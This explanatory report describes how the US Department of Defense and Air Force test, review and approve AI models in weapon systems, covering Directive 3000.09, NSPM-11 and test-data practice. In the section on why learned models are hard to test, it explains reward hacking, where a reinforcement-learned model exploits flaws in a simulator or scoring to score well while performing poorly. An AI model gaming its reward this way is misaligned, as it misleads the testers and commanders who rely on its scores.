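# How the US Department of Defense and the Air Force Establish Trust in AI Models in Weapon Systems

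## What does it mean to trust an AI model in a weapon?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, puts machine-learned models into weapons and into the systems that help people aim them. To make such a model, developers give a program many examples and adjust it to correct its wrong outputs until it does the task, rather than writing out the procedure themselves. The resulting model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a system that interprets images can have hundreds of millions of them. Maven, a flagship DoD project that began in 2017, uses machine learning to find and identify objects in images and video. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that officials had counted 378 uses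 of AI across the department by February 2026. The projects that GAO surveyed included weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

Before one of these models goes into service, someone has to show that it behaves predictably, and someone else has to decide that the evidence is good enough. The Air Force has done this for aircraft and missiles for about seventy years, but learned models don't satisfy several of the assumptions behind its methods.

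### Where the models sit

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which means that people have delegated a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of carrying out the task. A weapon can therefore act autonomously on hand-written rules, or use a learned model while an operator approves every shot.

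Learned models can do roughly five jobs in and around a weapon. Target-recognition models label what a sensor picks up. Navigation models work out where a craft is and where it can go. Flight-control models move the throttle and the control surfaces. Tactical-decision models choose a manoeuvre or decide when to attack or break off. Planning aids, which staff officers use away from the weapon, rank targets or propose courses of action.

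AI models that recognize targets or make tactical decisions can lead directly to the use of force, because their output can determine what a weapon hits and when. Navigation and flight-control errors can also kill people, by causing a crash or bringing a weapon down in the wrong place. People can reject the advice of a planning aid, though this safeguard may be weakening. An AI strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026) set up a project to build AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

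The same recognition model could serve in an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on what its builders connect it to. DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's rule for approving such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions are based on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

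### Three things that people call trust

Air Force crews have long trusted new equipment because they trusted the people who tested it. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force), a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, described that relationship. People tend to treat trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter. The test community clears a radar, crews learn its limits in class and in the simulator, and then they fly with it. The report expressed doubt that this kind of trust would carry over to AI, for which testers had neither a comparable record nor settled procedures.

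It preferred the term "justified confidence", meaning confidence based on evidence about how a system behaves in stated conditions. This confidence is a matter of degree, and it carries over poorly to other conditions. For example, a system's good record over desert is weak evidence of how it will perform over forest.

Trust can also mean an operator's reliance on the system. This trust is calibrated when the operator relies on the system about as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. People err in both directions, and DoD's testers use the term "automation bias" for a consistent tendency to over- or underestimate a machine's dependability. Measuring this kind of trust requires experiments on people as well as software.

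After testing, an official must decide whether to approve the weapon. Some risk always remains, and an official who approves the weapon accepts that risk on behalf of everyone it might hit by mistake. The official cannot decide on evidence alone, because the decision also depends on the weapon's purpose and the consequences of waiting.

David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for DoD, has offered definitions that tie these together, and the National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt them. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. A model with an excellent laboratory record therefore fails Tate's test if its operators habitually misread its output. A system is assured when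 the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts.

Confidence, reliance and acceptance can easily diverge in practice. Operators may ignore a good model or rely on one that hasn't been tested properly. An official may approve a weapon on little evidence because there is a war. Hegseth's January memorandum concerns acceptance. In it, he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. Whether or not that judgement is right, it provides no information about how a given model behaves. In a strategy cleared for publication in April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) asks testers for enough evidence to support a rapid fielding decision, in proportion to the mission's risk, rather than "an exhaustive checklist".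 That standard is defensible if someone has worked out how much evidence is enough, which the National Academies committee still regarded as an open question in 2023.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a contractor builds a model that recognises vehicles in aerial images, so that a drone crew can tell tanks from trucks and buses.

Verification is checking that the model meets its specification. If the contract asks for a model that finds 90% of tanks in daylight pictures of a certain sharpness, testers gather such pictures and count. Validation is checking that the model does what its users need in the setting they have in mind. The contract may have described open desert while the crews fly over snowy woodland, where half the tanks sit under nets. A model can pass verification and fail validation, and then the fault lies in the specification. (Machine-learning engineers muddy this by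 giving the name "validation data" to the pictures they use for tuning a model during training, which is a different thing.)

A model's score depends on what testers count. Suppose they show it 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and it labels 120 as tanks, 90 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are right, is 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 vehicles that it correctly sorts into tanks and everything else, is 96%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would not know that one in four of the vehicles labeled as tanks was something else.

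Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and learn what the system can do. Here it would mean running the model on pictures not used in training, varying the blur, the camera's height and the angle of the sun, and later testing it in flight with a real camera. In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system in realistic conditions, in tests run by people independent of the developer. An ordinary drone crew would use the model to carry out a mission on a tiring day, with decoys on the ground.

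Developmental and operational testing have traditionally been separate phases for aircraft. A system that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it goes back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee found no such clear separation for AI, where developers keep changing the model after users have it. The phases are becoming less separate for aircraft too. In June 2026 the Air Force Test Center flew its first T-7A training jet sortie with developmental and operational test aircrew aboard together.

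### Why learned models are hard to test

In its guidebook DoD treats older, rule-based AI as "just software", which testers know how to handle. The trouble starts with learning.

The vehicle model learned what a tank looks like from its training pictures, not from rules that people wrote. It stores that knowledge in millions of parameters, most of which a person cannot interpret. If nearly every tank in the pictures stood on sand, the model may have partly learned to recognise sand. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the model, checking that the pictures cover all the cases that matter in realistic proportions. Models for tactical decisions have a related weakness. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, usually in simulation, and is adjusted to favour what scored well. Such a model can learn to exploit a flaw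 in the simulator or the scoring, which engineers call reward hacking, and then perform poorly in the air despite high scores in training.

Small changes in the input can also flip the output, and the usual way of testing a weapon relies on this not happening. Within its performance envelope, a range of heights, speeds and weather, an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. Engineers can use physics to anticipate where it will change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. So testers can fly a modest number of points in the envelope and interpolate the rest, a method that statisticians call design of experiments. Interpolation is less reliable for a learned model. The vehicle model may do well from 1,000 metres and from 2,000 but badly from 1,500, because its failures can be scattered through the middle of the range, and in most cases no theory predicts where. The Department of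 Defense warns its testers that design of experiments tends to overestimate how predictable these systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. It advises them to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst case by adversarial search, in which they use the result of each test to choose the next one. Even repeating a failure can be difficult, because the testers may be unable to reproduce the exact input.

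Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can put a bound on the worst error for some models. But engineers from the chipmaker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that they knew of no formal method for showing that an AI model is correct. Both can be true because proving that a model will give the same label when a picture changes slightly doesn't show that the label is right.

The committee called it a certainty that fielded models will be used in situations absent from their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. On a road, weather and new kinds of car cause it. In war, the enemy has a strong reason to cause it, with new camouflage or with patterns that a person would hardly notice but that cause errors in an image-recognition model.

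A model that does poorly in snow can be retrained on new pictures, but retraining can change parameters throughout the model and may make it less reliable in the desert. Strictly speaking, the earlier tests were of a different system. Directive 3000.09 calls for new testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The National Academies committee agreed with DoD's operational testers that each substantive update to a model in a mission-critical or safety-critical system should go through an operational test before it is fielded, even if only a short one in simulation. The committee expected later updates to need less testing than early ones. In 2023, when few models were in service, it also noted that the Air Force's operational units had no staff or equipment to monitor, retrain and recertify models.

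### Who does what

At the DoD level, guidance for developmental testing, including the 2025 guidebook, comes from the office of the Director of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, which belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for operational testing and gives the secretary and Congress independent assessments of major weapons. The Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for AI policy and for what DoD calls Responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office had become the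 Super Intelligence Office.

In August 2025 DoD moved that office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary now oversees AI policy, developmental test guidance and, since January 2026, a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Of the three offices, only the operational test director's is outside that under secretary's chain of command.

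The Air Force Research Laboratory develops the technology before a programme office buys the weapon and draws up the master plan for testing it. The Air Force Test Center, which has wings at Edwards and Eglin air bases and a school for test pilots, carries out developmental testing. Arellano's *AFTC reshapes developmental test for faster capability delivery* describes the center's effort in 2026 to get involved earlier in design. The separate Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center carries out operational testing. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that "portfolio acquisition executives", each in charge of a family of related programmes, had replaced the program executive officers above the programme offices.

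### The five ethical principles

Much of DoD's policy on testing AI refers back to five principles. They began as a 2019 proposal in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the work of an advisory panel, and the secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020. The Department of Defense applied them to combat and non-combat uses alike. In substance they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
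- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how its developers made it, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

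The last three are the most relevant to testing. For the vehicle model, they would mean that a tester can find out which images it was trained on, that someone has documented the altitudes and seasons it is suited for, and that the crew can turn it off.

The principles still apply, at least formally. Hegseth's January memorandum neither names nor rescinds them. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it redefines Responsible AI as employing objective models free of vendors' limits on lawful military use. It also orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum. Defense One (2026) interpreted the document as counting ethical considerations among the blockers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* concluded more mildly that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints. The text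 fits the milder reading better, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the 2020 principles. The Air Force's April strategy, however, sets out its own guiding principles and does not list the department's five.

The principles apply to weapons most firmly through a sentence in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered DoD to review and update the directive within 90 days, as discussed in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. How firmly the principles will apply to weapons depends largely on whether the revised directive keeps that sentence.

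## What must be approved before an autonomous weapon is built or fielded?

DoD has required special approval for autonomous weapons since 21 November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. DoD must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one was due. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

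The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. No new text was public as of 6 December 2026, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force.

### Who selects the target

Only autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, and the directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. When a gunner picks out one tank and fires a missile at it, the gunner has selected the target. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and tracks the tank through smoke.

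An operator may also select what the directive calls a specific target group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a type of target does not count, so a missile sent to destroy any T-72 it finds is autonomous even though a person chose the T-72 as the type.

Some fire-and-forget missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons because they lock on only after launch, when the crew may no longer be able to check what the seeker has found. DoD still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends partly on crew behavior, which testers cannot establish by examining the missile.

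The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. The weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, even though a person watches and can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by hand, or unarmed craft. It applies only to weapon systems, and that limit becomes a problem once software starts recommending targets.

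### Human judgment, but not a human in the loop

Every such weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the directive's best-known phrase, but its glossary does not define it. Reviewers must check that the design allows for this judgment in the planning and employment of the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise it by choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of target, long before the weapon detects anything.

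Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack, and the phrase appears nowhere in its text. The directive explains how to get approval for weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator". Horowitz said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Many people nevertheless believe that it requires a human in the loop, and DoD officials have encouraged this belief. In June 2026, one of them told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

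The official's statement is true if being in the loop only means that somebody activated the weapon and answers for the result. The rest of the statement suggests this meaning, since it places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. But by that definition, a landmine also has a human in the loop. The word "always" may not describe practice accurately either. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, often have an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and fires faster than a person could. Breaking Defense noted in a longer article on the rewrite that Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

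The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions are theirs, and how to switch functions on and off. The people who authorise or direct its use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

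### Testing and legal review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through developmental and operational testing, whichever route DoD uses to buy it. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which may appear only when the parts work together. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software on new data. Changes made after the initial operational test need further tests to check that critical safety features still work. The directive leaves the methods to the testing offices.

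Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. This does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Unintended engagements include any use of force against people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack, so someone has to decide how many of these are acceptable.

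Lawyers conduct a separate review whenever DoD acquires or modifies one of these weapons, including those that need no senior approval. They check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. One legal question is whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. If it uses a learned model, the lawyers must rely largely on error rates that testers measure under realistic conditions.

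### The two senior reviews

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, are among the three at both stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
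| Third approver | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Errors | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets | Tests have shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
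| Change over time | No separate check | A monitoring regime can detect changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

For a major programme, formal development begins at what DoD calls Milestone B. Laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments come before that point and need no approval. In 2023 Breaking Defense placed the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, in this exempt stage. But calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the review before fielding, because the directive counts any weapon made available for operational use as fielded.

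A working group supports the approvers. It includes representatives of the general counsel, the Joint Staff, the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The operational test director advises the approvers but is not one of them, so they can approve a weapon despite that office's doubts.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear how much a model can be retrained before the weapon needs a new approval.

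### Three invented weapons

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior reviews. It comes down to these questions, and a yes to any of them means that it does not:

1. Will people use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or does an earlier approval already cover it?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, meaning equipment and not people, to defend a base or a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks?
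3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

An anti-tank missile might use a learned image-recognition model to stay pointed at one tank that the crew has marked on a screen. The answer to question 1 is yes, and the missile goes through ordinary acquisition. If the maker adds a mode in which the crew draws a box on a map and the missile attacks any tank it finds there, every answer becomes no. The missile then needs both senior reviews, even if its model has not changed.

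The next example is an automatic gun that protects an air base against drones. When a swarm arrives, a sergeant lets the gun choose its own targets and stands ready to stop it. Question 2 exempts this gun. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered a gun that is located elsewhere and defends the base over a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, a distant supervisor may be unable to see or stop what the gun does, but the rule still lets it fire. The exemption does not apply if the base commander also wants the gun to shoot at people climbing the fence, because it covers only materiel targets.

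The last weapon is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over enemy territory for hours, looks for mobile missile launchers and bombs those it finds without an operator's approval. The answer to all four questions is no, so it needs two senior reviews. If it passes and the Air Force retrains its model a year later to attack supply trucks near towns, it should go through two more reviews, because the targets and the surroundings have changed.

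Its builders might argue that the aircraft defends other drones, which would qualify it for the exemption in question 3 if an operator supervised it. DoD added that exemption in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory, because the weapon could count as defending the drone. He also called the exemption vague about what is inside the target, because enemy tanks are materiel but usually have people in them.

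The programme that builds a weapon is normally the first to answer these questions. DoD's acquisition guidance is supposed to require the programme to record why an exemption applies, but the working group gives its opinion only when a service or agency asks for one.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the officials who sit on the reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment still apply. The directive does not define urgent military need, set an expiry date for waivers or require DoD to publish them. The Barrier Removal Board may now offer another way to avoid the senior review, because a directive, not a statute, requires it.

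### What DoD has disclosed about its reviews

In 2019 a DoD spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need it, or DoD had waived the review for those that did. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions to avoid two rounds of senior review.

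DoD later stopped answering questions about specific weapons. In January 2023 it told groups linked to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it could not comment on them, and that September a spokesperson gave much the same reply to DefenseScoop (2023). Two months later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a programme to field large numbers of cheap uncrewed craft, which was likely to make the reviews more relevant. The public cannot tell which weapons, if any, have since passed review, failed it or received a waiver.

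DoD has military reasons for this secrecy, since the name of a weapon under review could reveal what it can do. But it could publish yearly totals without naming any weapons. Without those totals, nobody outside DoD can tell whether the review is working or programmes are avoiding it. Programmes do not always follow DoD's other AI guidelines closely, according to officials Eisner cited in October 2026, so their own classifications deserve some checking.

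### The overdue revision

The order to revise the directive forms a small part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. Memorandum 11 covers AI across DoD, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. Its policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
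- Adaptation: they draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where that will not do.
- Assurance: they make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they test them. They also ensure that no company can disable or alter a system that troops depend on, a demand that bears on DoD's dispute with AI companies.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties.

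The assurance pillar sets a demanding standard for weapons because Memorandum 11 defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". DoD's principle of reliability covers only a system's defined uses. Performance outside those uses is harder to show for a learned model because of distribution shift. The memorandum gave DoD and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and called for plans for an AI test range.

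Only one sentence in the memorandum covers autonomous weapons, and it orders the update of the directive and a yearly review. The update must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the four pillars. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force or the department's ethical principles, so the secretary could keep or drop either.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to give troops the best AI while ensuring responsible use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's passages on rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). For weapons, the text supports the journal's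 reading better than the idea that the guardrails are already gone, because it removes nothing from Directive 3000.09 and leaves the real decision to the update.

By early December, three months after that update was due, no new version had appeared publicly. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text in mid-August 2026. DoD may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication.

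On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its planners would discuss acquisition powers with Congress. The reported milestones do not include a new Directive 3000.09. The 2023 directive would apply to the command, as it does to all of DoD, but it requires only the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the directive will need to include it in that requirement.

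### Should the rule change?

Advocates of faster approval point to how quickly adversaries are moving. Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and describes rivals who deploy autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Drones have made the argument more urgent. When Hegseth issued a directive in October 2026 to speed up defences against them, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month, Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

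The senior review is an unlikely cause of these delays. No weapon had needed it by 2019, and a supervised gun that protects a base from drones is exempt. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, both told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite had made the process clearer, and Klare thought it had also made it easier. The prospect of a review could still discourage programmes from proposing autonomous weapons, and the record would not show it. If so, the remedy would be better guidance and a deadline for the reviewers. Removing the review would save little time if gathering the test evidence is the slow part, because programmes would still have to test their weapons.

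Other critics think the definitions are out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in 2026 that the software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The 2023 text does leave a gap, because when software proposes a target and an operator approves it, the operator counts as having selected the target, however little time they had. NOTUS cited reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds. It also described a mistaken US strike on a girls' school, which a reportedly outdated target record had listed as a military site. Human approval is a weak safeguard against that kind of error if the person approving the strike sees only the record.

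However, a broad new definition could send a lot of staff software to officials who have time to examine only a few weapons properly. Reopening the definitions would also give DoD a chance to narrow them. Just Security argued in July for an update instead of an overhaul, and the case for restraint is good because it still makes sense to ask who selects the target when the system is software. DoD could require testing and legal review of targeting software without sending all of it to the senior reviewers.

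Defenders of the existing safeguards fear that a rushed update will weaken them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. His argument is against autonomous weapons in general, which the current directive already permits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, and Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

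Horowitz worries less about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since commanders have little use for a weapon that misses. But the military has a stronger incentive to prevent failures that lose battles or kill American troops than failures that kill civilians, such as when a model mistakes a bus for a tank. The directive requires named officials to check for that risk before development begins, which is a good reason to keep the review even if DoD speeds it up.

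### What Congress may put into law

Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 to ask what was going into the update, and had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him. Other senators turned to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Arms Control Today reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved rules on supervision of autonomous weapons, ways for people to intervene, fail-safes, record-keeping and a repository of incidents. According to NOTUS, the Senate's bill would also write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make DoD share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

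O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force. The bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive, and neither the bill nor the directive specifies what that judgment would involve.

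A law would still change a good deal, because the secretary can rewrite a directive alone and the Barrier Removal Board can waive one, but neither can set aside a statute unless Congress provides for it. Horowitz, though confident in the military, told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law that secures the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that new technology could make any policy outdated within six months. That is a reason to put duties such as supervision and reporting in law and leave technical standards to the directive. On 3 December 2026 Congress was still deciding what the bill would contain, and none of these provisions had become law.

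## How are the model and the weapon tested?

Suppose the Air Force wants to put the vehicle-recognition model into an armed drone. The model will draw a box around each tank it finds, and a crew on the ground will choose which tank to attack. Because the crew chooses the target, the drone is semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but no senior review. Testing starts with the contractor's pictures, long before the drone flies, and continues for as long as the drone is in service.

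### Which documents bind the testers

The Department of Defense has binding rules for operational testing and for live fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and destroys its targets. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) applies to weapons of every kind, including secret ones. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds requirements for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The main AI documents on developmental testing only give advice. They are the February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which states that it "is not a directive". The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024) had earlier published four frameworks for planning tests.

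| Document | Force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98, December 2024 | Binding | Trials of the complete weapon with trained users in realistic conditions |
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Binding | Withheld test data, access to the vendor's model, attacks on the model, triggers for retesting |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Advice | Methods for checking data, choosing metrics, validating simulators and detecting drift |
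| Guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Advice | Methods for testing how a machine senses, decides and acts, whether it uses learned models or complex rules |
| CDAO frameworks, May 2024 | Advice | Test strategies for the model, its integration, its users and its operation |

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers give the model the right answer for each training example. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the vehicle model but not a model that learned air combat by trial and error in a simulator. Instruction 5000.98 still applies to a weapon that contains such a model, but the weapon's testers have no binding manual for the AI.

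None of these documents appears to have been replaced in 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to 10 July and shows no changes to Manual 5000.101. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists no replacement for Instruction 5000.98 or the February guidebook up to April. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page listed no updates in April, and CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still linked to all four frameworks in July. The department's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), in force since 25 February, adds rules for developmental testing against cyberattack.

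GAO reported that, as of March 2026, DoD planned a broader revision of its test policies by the end of the year. GAO had made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuing feedback from users. DoD accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The revision could change the duties in Manual 5000.101, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive those that no statute requires. The basic duty to put major weapons through operational and live fire tests is more secure, because Congress has written it into law.

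### Preparing and dividing the pictures

Suppose the contractor has 50,000 aerial images in which people have marked every vehicle. Its engineers delete corrupt files and duplicates, correct wrong labels and put the images on a common scale. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense. They can divide the rest into five parts, train a model on four and check it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for checking.

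If the model were tested only on these pictures, the contractor would be evaluating its own work. Manual 5000.101 therefore distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers use training data to teach the model and validation data to tune it. They share the test data with government testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers withhold the independent test data from developers, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme appoints to manage the test sets.

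The independent set must not contain any picture from the other sets. This rule is not enough for aerial video, because two frames taken a second apart are different pictures of the same tank in the same light. A model could do well on the second by memorizing the first. Testers can prevent this by keeping all the pictures from one flight in the same set.

The Department of Defense also wants the independent set to mix familiar and new conditions, and to allow for faulty inputs. It makes sense to report the results for familiar and new conditions separately, because an average can misrepresent both. For example, the model might find 92% of tanks in familiar terrain but only 55% elsewhere.

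The contractor may have few pictures of tanks under nets in snow, so it makes some with computer graphics. These synthetic pictures help only if they share the patterns that matter in real ones, and nobody knows in advance which patterns the model will use. DoD suggests comparing the two sets with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which pictures in a collection differ. If the results for the synthetic and real pictures are very different, the graphics program probably has a flaw. A close match is weaker evidence that the synthetic pictures will help, because the model may rely on a small detail that the analysis misses.

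Manual 5000.101 allows synthetic pictures in the independent test set too. If the contractor and the testers use the same graphics program, a high score may show only that the model has learned to recognise that program's tanks. The test plan must identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and the score on real pictures is the one to check first.

CDAO provides software for some of these checks through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes as a set of tools that work together. According to documentation from OpenTeams, a software company, one of the tools, DataEval, finds duplicates and outliers and looks for correlations that a model could use as a shortcut. If nearly every tank in the collection stands on sand, developers can use this kind of check to discover that before they train the model.

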